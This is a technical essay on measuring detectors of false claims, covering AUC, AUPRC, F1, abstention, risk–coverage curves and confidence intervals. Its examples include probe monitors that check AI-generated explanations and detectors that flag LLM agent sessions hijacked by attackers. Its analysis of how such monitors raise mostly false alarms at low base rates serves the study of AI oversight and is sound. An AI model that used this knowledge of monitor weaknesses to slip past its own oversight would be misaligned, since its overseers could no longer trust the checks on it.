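AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. If we set the threshold at a true claim's score, recall is the share of false claims that score higher. Averaging that recall over all true claims gives both the area and the probability of a correctly ranked pair.

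*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) writes the area in a form that makes its weakness easy to see:

AUC = ∫₀¹ ROC(*u*) d*u*

Here ROC(*u*) is the highest recall achievable with a false-positive rate of at most *u*. The integral weights all false-positive rates from 0 to 100% equally, so rates up to 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. But at a base rate of 1%, a detector with a false-positive rate much above 1% raises more false alarms than correct flags, even with perfect recall. Most of the AUC therefore comes from thresholds that are unsuitable when most flags need to be correct.

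### An AUC of 0.95 at a base rate of 1%

To get from AUC to precision, we have to assume something about the scores. A common choice is that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same variance. Suppose true claims have a mean of 0, false claims have a mean of *d*, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random false score and a random true one is then normal with mean *d* and variance 2, so

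AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.95 requires *d* ≈ 2.33. The threshold that exactly 1% of true claims exceed is also about 2.33. It therefore sits at the mean score of the false claims, and half of them exceed it. At a base rate of 1%, precision is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

Other thresholds for the same detector give these results on 10,000 claims, of which 100 are false:

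| False-positive rate | Recall | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 75% | 495 | 13% |
| 1% | 50% | 99 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 10 | 69% |

The detector can reach a decent precision only by missing most of the false claims. On the same assumption, the detector in the ten-thousand-claim example has an AUC of about 0.98, yet almost 85% of its flags are wrong at the chosen threshold.

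Real scores need not be normal, and detectors with the same AUC can differ much more than this table suggests. Take two invented detectors, again with 100 false claims and 9,900 true ones:

- Detector A gives 90 of the false claims higher scores than any true claim, and scores the other 10 no differently from true claims.
- Detector B gives 495 of the true claims (5%) higher scores than any false claim, and ranks everything else perfectly.

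Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.95. An operator using detector A can catch 90 false claims without any false alarms. With detector B, the operator has to go through 495 true claims before reaching the first false one, and precision never gets above 16.8%.

### The Pythia monitor with rare false claims

Dingeto's monitor on Pythia-160M, which used a probe to check whether words named in an explanation really occurred in the text, had an AUC of 0.965, a recall of 93% and a precision of 87%. Dingeto doesn't state what share of the claims in that test were false. If it was 56%, as in the main audit of the same model, the false-positive rate was about 17%, as estimated earlier. With the same recall and false-positive rate, but with only 1.5% of claims false, precision would be

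0.015 × 0.93 / (0.015 × 0.93 + 0.985 × 0.174) ≈ 7.5%

That is about 12 false alarms for every false claim caught. This figure follows from the 56% assumption, and Dingeto does not report it. Precision would still be low if that assumption were somewhat off. If half the claims in the test were false, the false-positive rate would be about 14%, and precision at a base rate of 1.5% would be about 9%.

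The AUC gives a rough check on the assumption that 56% of claims were false. If the scores for true and false claims are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.965 implies a recall of about 95% at a false-positive rate of 17%, close to the reported 93%. If 1.5% of claims were false, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% to reach 87% precision, and the same AUC would then imply a recall of about 38%. The reported recall therefore favours the 56% assumption, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because a detector with scores distributed like detector A's could have an AUC of 0.965 and still raise very few false alarms.

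### Detectors of hijacked agents

Measured error rates from a study of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the log of a finished session and score how likely it is that an attacker took over the agent. The study first examined eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

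Their test set had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked training sessions, then measured recall and the false-positive rate on the test set. Finally, they used the precision formula to calculate what each detector's precision would be if only 2% of sessions were hijacked.

| Detector | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
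|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Small neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |

The logistic regression would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The neural network would do better, mostly because its false-positive rate is lower, but about three quarters of its alerts would still be false. One detector, which read the full text of each session, had an AUC of 0.999 and flagged no harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this result to wording that the generator of the synthetic data left in each kind of session, so the result isn't good evidence that the task is easy.

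Another of their comparisons shows that detectors with nearly the same AUC can differ widely in precision. They ran a released monitor, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, on a second benchmark with two different language models. The AUCs were 0.930 and 0.934. Under the monitor's own rule for raising an alert, the version with the lower AUC flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the other flagged 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, their precision would be 9.6% and 32%, respectively. The 32% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 to 59%, and the same version's precision on the main test set would be only 5.4%.

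The formula also assumes that harmless cases are as hard to classify in use as in the test. Of the 825 harmless sessions, 27% were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from hijacked sessions. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of these, against 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

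Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare attacks are. This is reasonable for small changes in the attack rate, since replacing ordinary sessions with hard ones cut precision by a factor of three. But the attack rate had a larger effect over the whole range they consider. As the share of hijacked sessions rises from 1 to 10%, the precision given by the formula rises from 3.9 to 31%, a factor of about eight.

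In explanations, too, a probe that partly detects obscurity will flag true claims about obscure people far more often than true claims about famous ones. A test with mostly easy true claims, such as those about famous people, will therefore overstate precision, even after an evaluator corrects for the base rate. It will also overstate the AUC, because changing the base rate leaves the AUC unchanged only if the true claims keep the same distribution of scores.

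### The case for precision–recall curves

One response to these problems is to plot precision against recall instead of recall against the false-positive rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots can deceive readers when one class is rare, because readers misinterpret specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. In the ten-thousand-claim example, a detector with 95% specificity still flags 495 true claims, even though 95% sounds as if few alarms will be false. A precision-recall plot shows the detector's 15.4% precision directly.

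Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*, also recommend precision–recall curves for highly skewed data. They prove that one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of its precision–recall curve. This follows from the precision formula, because at a given recall and base rate, a lower false-positive rate always means a higher precision.

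When two detectors' curves cross, AUC and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, can rank the detectors differently. Davis and Goadrich note that an algorithm that optimises AUC won't necessarily optimise AUPRC. Detectors A and B are an extreme example. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a base rate of 1% the AUPRC is about 0.90 for A and 0.09 for B. AUPRC ranks them correctly for anyone who plans to read only the highest-scoring claims.

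This advice has become standard. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUPRC is more informative under severe imbalance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates methods for detecting false answers from language models, reports both AUROC and AUPRC and calls AUPRC particularly valuable because correct answers may outnumber false ones. That may not hold in its own tests, where it reports that the models had low accuracy.

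### McDermott and colleagues' objection

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that AUPRC is better when positives are rare. Their main theorem expresses both areas as averages of false-positive rates. In the terms used here, it goes as follows:

1. Pick a false claim at random and put the threshold at its score, *t*.
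2. Find the false-positive rate at that threshold, *F*(*t*). This is the share of true claims that score higher than the chosen false claim.
3. Average *F*(*t*) over all false claims. The result is the chance that a random true claim outranks a random false one, so AUC is one minus this average.
4. For AUPRC, first divide each *F*(*t*) by the flag rate *Q*(*t*), the share of all claims above the threshold. Multiplying by 1 − π then gives the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus the precision.

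The two formulas are therefore

AUC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of *F*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)

For a given dataset, π is fixed, so the only difference that depends on the detector is the division by *Q*(*t*). At a high threshold, the detector flags very few claims, so *Q*(*t*) is small and each true claim flagged by mistake has a much larger effect than it would at a low threshold.

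Suppose a detector scores ten claims and, from the highest score to the lowest, they are true, false, true, true, true, false, true, true, true, true. Swapping either the second or the sixth claim, which are false, with the true claim directly above it would improve the ranking. AUPRC here is the average of the precision at each false claim.

| Ranking | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.42 |
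| False claim moves from second to first | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| False claim moves from sixth to fifth | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Each swap corrects one of the 16 pairs, so both raise AUC by the same amount. The swap at the top raises AUPRC by 0.25, while the one lower down raises it by only 0.03. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for mistakes between neighbouring claims in the ranking.

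Whether AUPRC's extra weight on the top of the ranking is useful depends on what the detector is for. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and equal treatment of different groups isn't required, as when chemists can afford to test only a few candidate drugs. They recommend AUC when missing a positive is the worse mistake, or when comparing models without a particular use in mind. The choice doesn't depend on how rare positives are. An auditor who has time to read only the 50 highest-scoring claims should care about the top of the ranking, while one who must catch nearly every false claim about a drug dose should care about the false claims with the lowest scores.

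McDermott and colleagues' objection about subgroups is more serious for anyone who uses AUPRC to choose a detector. Suppose the data contain two groups, and one has a much lower rate of positives than the other. The low-rate group will have few high scores, so most of the mistakes that AUPRC weights heavily will be in the high-rate group. They prove that if the scores are well calibrated for the low-rate group, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the high-rate group as the low-rate group's share of positives approaches zero.

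One test of this used simulated groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. A procedure repeatedly tried 15 small random reorderings of the scores and kept the best. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUC improved both. The effect was weaker on four real datasets. There, the bias towards the group with the higher rate grew with the gap between the groups' rates, and the results were mixed where the rates were similar.

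Explanations contain groups like these, since claims about names and quotations are false more often than claims about themes. A developer who selects detectors by AUPRC on the pooled claims may choose one that works well on names and poorly on themes. Reporting results separately for each type of claim would reveal this.

McDermott and colleagues also traced how the general rule spread. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that state it. Of these, 167 cite nothing, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation is to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision–recall curve but never claim that the area under it is the better summary. The curve shows readers the precision at the recall that matters to them, whereas the area averages over recalls that may not matter.

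The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that readers need precision to know what share of alarms will be false, and McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is a poor reason to rank detectors by AUPRC. Neither AUC nor AUPRC gives the number of false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes this point about software that looks for early oesophageal cancer.

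### Why AUPRC values don't travel

A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5 on any dataset. Its AUPRC equals the base rate, which is the share of claims that are false, because at any threshold it flags a random sample of the claims and the same share of that sample is false. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half the claims are false, but 50 times the chance level if 1% are.

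The AUPRC of Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression depends on how common hijacked sessions are. With the same scores on the same sessions, it is 0.156 if 1% of sessions are hijacked, 0.232 if 2% are, and 0.523 if 10% are. At all three rates the detector does better than random scores, which average 0.011, 0.022 and 0.102. Someone who saw 0.523 in one paper and 0.156 in another could easily conclude that the detectors differed.

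To make values comparable, Abbasi and colleagues calculate AUPRC at a stated base rate. They measure recall and the false-positive rate at every threshold on the full test set, put the chosen π into the precision formula, and weight each precision by the recall gained at that threshold:

AUPRC at π = Σ_k (*R_k* − *R*_(k−1)) × precision(*R_k*, *F_k*, π)

Anyone with the scores and labels from a test set can correct for the base rate. This correction doesn't account for a test set whose true claims are unusually easy to classify.

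AUC doesn't need to be corrected for the error rate, so it is a reasonable way to compare detectors across datasets with very different error rates. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting false answers on 17 datasets, uses it as the primary metric. The results can show which method ranks answers better on a dataset, but readers can't work out from AUC alone how many of a method's alarms would be correct.

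### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is misleading when false claims are rare because it depends mostly on how the detector handles true claims, as in the ten-thousand-claim example. Balanced accuracy gives true and false claims equal weight by averaging recall with the share of true claims that the detector doesn't flag. For the example detector, it is (90% + 95%)/2 = 92.5% at every base rate, so, like AUC, it doesn't show what share of alarms are false.

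F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 does account for false alarms. With recall and the false-positive rate fixed, the example detector's F1 falls from 0.92 at a base rate of 50% to 0.26 at 1% and 0.03 at 0.1%. But this dependence on the base rate makes F1 as hard to compare across datasets as AUPRC. Flagging every claim gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the claims are false and 0.02 when 1% are. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, so two detectors can have the same F1 even if one has high precision and low recall and the other has the reverse.

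*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) considers another single-number summary, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It handles imbalance better than many metrics, but it is harder to interpret and can become unstable when positives are extremely rare. Reporting precision and recall together is more useful than reporting either single-number summary.

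### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Another option is to fix the false-positive rate at a level that would be acceptable in use and report the recall there. The choice of level matters a great deal. Even with perfect recall, precision at a base rate of 1% can't exceed these limits:

| False-positive rate | Highest possible precision at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

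Obeso and colleagues reported that their linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 65% of false entities in long answers at a false-positive rate of 10%. That rate is sensible for data with many false entities, but if only 1% of entities were false, precision would be about 6%. Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower would be much more useful in that case, but estimating it from the result at 10% would require assuming a shape for the ROC curve.

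A measure of this kind can also show when a higher AUC has little practical value. Liang and Wang's neural network had a higher AUC but almost no gain in recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

Recall at one false-positive rate depends on a single point of the curve. Partial AUC covers a range instead, by averaging recall over all false-positive rates up to a limit *c*:

partial AUC = (1/*c*) ∫₀ᶜ ROC(*u*) d*u*

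Some authors leave out the division by *c*, so readers need to check which version a paper uses. With *c* = 1%, the normal-score detector with an AUC of 0.95 has a partial AUC of about 0.37. Detector A scores 0.90 and detector B scores 0, although their ordinary AUCs are the same. Like ordinary AUC, partial AUC doesn't change with the base rate, but evaluators have to choose *c* with a base rate in mind.

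*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* instead limits the share of flags that are wrong and looks for the highest recall within that limit. This is closer to what a reviewer cares about, but a threshold that meets the limit on one dataset may far exceed it on another. Dingeto's tests with deliberately altered explanations use a similar measure, recall at 90% precision. Recall was 86% for the false words that lowered the reconstruction score least. If that test had equal numbers of true and false words, the false-positive rate would be about 10%. The same threshold would then have a precision of about 8% when one claim in a hundred is false.

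## What should be counted when the detector declines to judge some claims?

The measures described so far assume that a detector gives a verdict on every claim. Dingeto's discrepancy detector judges a claim only if a probe's confidence is above 0.9, so it often gives no verdict. Declining to give a verdict is called abstention, and coverage is the share of claims that the detector judges.

A detector that can decline to judge may flag a claim as false, pass it as true, or leave it unjudged. Someone who sees only the flags can't tell passed claims from unjudged ones, although they mean different things. In Dingeto's artificial stories, a confident probe agreed with every passed claim, but the detector gave no evidence either way about the unjudged ones.

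A truth probe can abstain too. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) set two bounds on a classifier's score, and the classifier abstains when the score falls between them. If the bounds were 0.1 and 0.8, for example, a detector would flag a claim that scores 0.9, pass one that scores 0.05 and leave one that scores 0.4 unjudged. They choose the bounds to raise the AUC on the judged cases, so this AUC excludes the difficult cases that the method set aside.

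"Coverage" has two other meanings in this literature. Statisticians use it for how often an interval contains the true value, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% confidence interval. Lek and colleagues use "confabulated token coverage" for the share of an explanation's tokens that are in unsupported or contradicted claims. A high share is bad, whereas high coverage by a detector is usually good.

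### One detector, several recalls

On the standard model in Dingeto's stories, the detector flagged 27 of the 1,200 claims about names, places and objects, and all 27 were false. The verbalizer also made 800 claims about activities and endings, which the activation could not hold. Of these, 698 were false, and the detector judged none of them.

Precision is 27 out of 27 with or without those 800 claims, because unjudged claims add no flags. Recall depends on which false claims we count:

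| False claims counted | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the detector judged | at least 27 | at most 100% |
| All those about names, places and objects | 733 | 3.7% |
| All false claims | 1,431 | 1.9% |

The recall on judged claims is uncertain because Dingeto doesn't report how many passed claims were false. The detector abstained on 63% of the 1,200 claims about names, places and objects, so it judged about 442 and passed about 415. If all 415 were true, the detector caught every false claim it judged, and only 6% of the judged claims were false, compared with 61% of all 1,200. Such a low rate is plausible because most of the judged claims were probably names. The model has to remember names for later in the story, and the verbalizer seems to have got most of them right.

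Some researchers prefer to count only judged cases. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of classifiers that can decline cases, the primary safety metric is the share of critical cases missed among those the classifier judged. This makes sense if a person examines every declined case. If nobody does, a detector can improve its score by declining to judge false claims it would otherwise have missed. A reader of the verbalizer's explanations sees all 1,431 false claims and is warned about 1.9% of them.

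Dingeto calls the abstentions on activities and endings correct, since a probe can't check content that the activation doesn't hold. But an auditor who knew that the activation couldn't hold this content could flag all 800 of these claims. Those flags would be right 87% of the time, and recall over all false claims would rise from 1.9% to 51%. With a real model, however, nobody has a list of what each activation can't hold.

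### From 37% to 100% coverage

RECAP, Dingeto's method of training a model to keep chosen content readable, raised coverage of claims about names, places and objects from 37% to 100%. Coverage of all 2,000 claims rose from 22% to only 60%, because the detector still judged none of the claims about activities and endings.

Precision did not improve. It was already 100% on the standard model, and it is undefined on the RECAP model, where the detector flagged nothing because there were no false claims left to catch. A detector that passed all 1,200 claims without reading the activation would also have made no mistakes. Recall over all claims fell from 27 of 1,431 to 0 of 706, although an auditor is clearly better off with the RECAP model.

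Indirect evidence suggests that the detector would have caught false claims about the chosen content. In all five of Dingeto's story runs with RECAP, separately trained probes read that content with 100% accuracy, so a false place name should have differed from what the probe read. Planting false claims in the explanations would test this directly. Dingeto ran such a test on Pythia-160M, but not in the story runs.

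### Risk–coverage curves

Machine learning researchers study abstention under the name selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One, *f*, gives an answer for each case *x*. The other, *g*, is 1 if the classifier gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. With *y* as the correct answer, and a loss ℓ that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

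coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / coverage

Risk is the share of the classifier's answers that are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier can bring risk to zero by refusing every case, so a risk figure means little without the coverage, which is the share of cases answered. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the classifier refuses more or fewer cases.

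*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network's confidence was the highest probability it gave to any class, and it answered only when this was above a cut-off. When it answered for every photograph, about 6.5% of its answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 4.9% when it answered for 96% of them, 2.6% at 90% and 0.9% at 79%, so refusing about a fifth of the photographs removed most of the errors.

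The curve is informative here because a classifier can't get a low error rate without recognising the photographs. The ten classes are equally common, so always naming the same class would be wrong 90% of the time.

### A low error rate without any detection

In the example with ten thousand claims, a detector that labels every claim true has a risk of 1% at full coverage, compared with about 5% for the detector that finds 90 false claims.

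Abstention doesn't fix this. Suppose the operator gives the same detector two thresholds, flagging the highest scores and passing the lowest, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Not judged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60 | 8 | 32 | 100 |
| True claims | 40 | 7,992 | 1,868 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 8,000 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 81%, and 48 of the 8,100 verdicts are wrong, a risk of 0.6%. Suppose the operator stops flagging claims, passes the same 8,000 and abstains on the other 2,000. Only 8 verdicts are then wrong, so risk falls to 0.1% at 80% coverage. Someone choosing by risk and coverage would probably prefer this second version, even though it never flags anything.

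In this example, false claims are also more common among the unjudged claims (1.7%) than in the whole set (1%). Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 selective classification methods on 44 datasets in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, and found that the classifiers similarly tended to decline a larger share of rare-class cases than of other cases. They checked for this by comparing the rare class's share of the judged cases with its share of all cases. In this example, those shares are 0.84% and 1%.

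### The area under the risk–coverage curve

Papers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for *N* cases, sorted from most to least confident:

AURC = (1/*N*) Σ_k *R_k*

*R_k* is the error rate among the *k* most confident answers. A wrong answer at position *r* counts in every *R_k* from *k* = *r* on, so it adds (1/*N*)(1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/*N*) to the average of *R_k* over all *N* values of *k*. With 10,000 cases, a mistake on the most confident answer adds about 14 times as much as a mistake halfway down the list.

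Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weight on confident mistakes is excessive. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers by all *N* cases instead of only the answered ones. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the share of all cases answered wrongly, averaged over cut-offs. Under AUGRC, a mistake at the top of the list counts only twice as much as one halfway down.

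Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and on five of them AUGRC put a different set or order of methods in the top three than AURC did. In one comparison, a method had the better AURC even though it was less accurate and ranked its predictions less well by confidence, because the other method made a few very confident mistakes. The photographs behind such mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A judge that mislabels claims could distort an AURC in the same way.

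But AUGRC doesn't solve the problem of rare false claims. Traub and colleagues show that

AUGRC = (1 − *A*) · *a* · (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

where *a* is accuracy at full coverage and *A* is the chance that a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one. If the example detector never flags anything and uses its scores only to decide when to abstain, *a* is 0.99. Its false claims are then its only mistakes, so *A* equals its ordinary AUC, about 0.98, and AUGRC is about 0.00025. If it flags 585 claims as before, *a* is 0.9495, and AUGRC can't be lower than about 0.0013 even if its confidence ranks all its mistakes perfectly. AUGRC therefore also favours the version that finds nothing.

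Both areas treat a missed false claim and a false alarm as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC can't distinguish two systems whose mistakes fall at the same positions, even if one system's mistakes are much more serious. AUGRC can use unequal weights. If an evaluator counted each missed false claim as 99 false alarms, the version that never flags would have a weighted total of 9,900 at full coverage, against 1,485 for the version with 585 flags. The evaluator would have to justify the weight of 99.

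Researchers have kept using AURC since this criticism, sometimes alongside other measures. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports it together with the error rate at coverages of 50, 70, 80 and 90%. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tries to reproduce an earlier result, but the original paper didn't state the range of coverage used to calculate its AURC. Clues in the original table pointed to different ranges, so the reproduction calculated the area both ways. It also warns against comparing AURC between datasets with different error rates.

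The formula above implies that AUGRC ranks methods with the same accuracy in the same order as *A*, the AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones. Reporting both for the same set of verdicts therefore adds no independent check.

### Reporting the three outcomes

It is more useful to report what happened to the claims. The table compares the three ways of using the example detector's scores, at a base rate of 1%:

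| | Pass every claim | Pass 8,000, never flag | Flag 100, pass 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 81% |
| Wrong verdicts among judged claims | 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Recall over all false claims | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Precision of flags | no flags | no flags | 60% |
| False claims among those passed | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Recall over all false claims is zero for the versions that never flag a claim. The share of false claims among those passed shows how informative a pass is only when compared with the base rate. The base rate here is 1%, so a share of 1% means that a pass carries no information, while a share of 0.1% means that a passed claim is a tenth as likely to be false as a randomly chosen one.

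Evaluators also need to say what happens to the unjudged claims. If the operator flags 100 claims and shows readers the other 9,900 unmarked, 40 of the unmarked claims (0.4%) are false, four times the share among passed claims alone. If a person checks the unjudged claims instead, they must make 1,900 more checks to find 32 false claims. With the version that never flags, 92 of the 2,000 unjudged claims are false, so sending them all to a reviewer amounts to flagging them with a precision of 4.6%.

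Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking whether a target is achievable before comparing confidence scores. If a system is right on a share *p* of cases and answers a share *c*, its accuracy on the answered cases can't exceed *p*/*c*. They tested eight small language models on diagnosing ultra-rare diseases, and none put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. Even if a model chose perfectly which 10% of cases to answer, its accuracy on them would be at most 46%. A detector's precision likewise can't exceed the base rate of false claims divided by the share of claims it flags. If 100 of 10,000 claims are false, a detector that flags 585 can have a precision of at most about 17%.

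These figures should be reported separately for each type of claim when coverage differs between types. Dingeto's 37% and 100% apply to names, places and objects, while coverage of activities and endings was zero on both models. On the RECAP model, none of the 1,200 passed claims were false. The share of false claims among the roughly 415 passed on the standard model is unknown, so there is no way to tell how reliable a pass was when 61% of the claims about names, places and objects were false.

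## How uncertain are figures based on a few false claims?

On the standard model in the artificial stories, Dingeto's detector flagged 27 claims, and all 27 were false. That is a measured precision of 100%, but a detector with a true precision of 95% would also get 27 out of 27 about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). A confidence interval gives the range of true precisions that are consistent with the result.

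### Three intervals for a proportion

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. Precision, recall and the false-positive rate are proportions, each with its own sample size *n*. This is the number of flags for precision, the number of false claims for recall, and the number of true claims for the false-positive rate. If only 20 of the 2,000 claims in a test are false, *n* for recall is 20.

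The most common interval uses the normal approximation. If *p̂* is the observed proportion, the interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

When *p̂* is 0 or 1, the square root is zero, so the interval has no width at all.

Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value *p* instead of from *p̂*. It contains every *p* for which the observed proportion lies within 1.96 standard errors, meaning that |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives

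[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the value of *p* that gives a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, and its upper limit is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low. For 27 correct flags out of 27, the lower limit solves *p*²⁷ = 0.025, which gives 87%, and the upper limit is 100%.

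The table compares the three on Dingeto's counts and on an invented test in which a detector flags 18 of 20 false claims and 99 of 1,980 true ones.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 27 flags correct | 100 to 100% | 87.5 to 100% | 87.2 to 100% |
| 27 of 733 false claims flagged | 2.3 to 5.0% | 2.5 to 5.3% | 2.4 to 5.3% |
| 18 of 20 false claims flagged | 76.9 to 103.1% | 69.9 to 97.2% | 68.3 to 98.8% |
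| 99 of 1,980 true claims flagged | 4.0 to 6.0% | 4.1 to 6.1% | 4.1 to 6.1% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters with 1,980 claims, but with 20, the normal interval extends above 100% and its lower limit is seven to nine percentage points higher than those of the other intervals.

Many researchers use the percentile bootstrap instead. A program draws *n* cases at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculates the proportion, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. This doesn't help with Dingeto's flags because all 27 are correct, so every resample has a precision of 100% and the interval is 100 to 100%.

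Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap's coverage was also well below 95% on small samples.

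Most of those true rates were far from 0 and 1, and the normal interval does much worse close to 0 or 1. Suppose a detector's true recall is 95% and the test has 20 false claims. The detector will flag all 20 in 36% of such tests, and the normal interval will then be 100% to 100%, which excludes the true recall. Under the binomial distribution, the normal interval contains the true recall in only 64% of tests, Wilson's in 92% and Clopper–Pearson's in 98%.

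Wilson's interval can therefore also contain the true value slightly less than 95% of the time. Its worst case occurs when an event is so rare that the sample will probably contain none. If the true false-positive rate is just under 0.18/*n*, there is a 16% chance of at least one false alarm, which is enough to put Wilson's lower limit above the true rate. The interval then makes the detector look slightly worse than it is. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but they are often wider than necessary.

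Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for ordinary use. The Bayesian method starts with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely and updates on the data. For Dingeto's flags, it gives an interval of 87.7 to 99.9%. Their advice is sensible in general, but Clopper–Pearson is better when someone will rely on the limit itself, for example to guarantee that a detector's precision is above some minimum.

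All these formulas assume that the labels are correct and that every claim was equally likely to be sampled. If evaluators sample some groups of claims more heavily than others, the recall estimate becomes a ratio of weighted counts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) reports that intervals from a common normal approximation for that case often contain the true recall less frequently than their stated confidence level implies.

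### When nothing happens in *n* trials

A test that finds no false alarms does not establish a false-positive rate of zero. If the true rate is *F*, the chance of seeing no false alarm among *n* true claims is (1 − *F*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *F* gives

*F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. This is the rule of three: if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is a little higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

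The rule also applies to the base rate. Someone who checks 300 claims and finds no false ones can't rule out a base rate of 1%.

In Dingeto's stories, 467 of the 1,200 claims about names, places and objects were true, and the detector flagged none of them. Its false-positive rate could still be 3/467, or 0.64%. Even a rate that low would make most flags wrong at a base rate of 1%, because the detector's recall was only 3.7%. A set of 100,000 claims would contain 1,000 false ones, of which the detector would flag about 37. It would also flag about 636 of the 99,000 true claims, so its precision would be 37/673, or about 5.5%.

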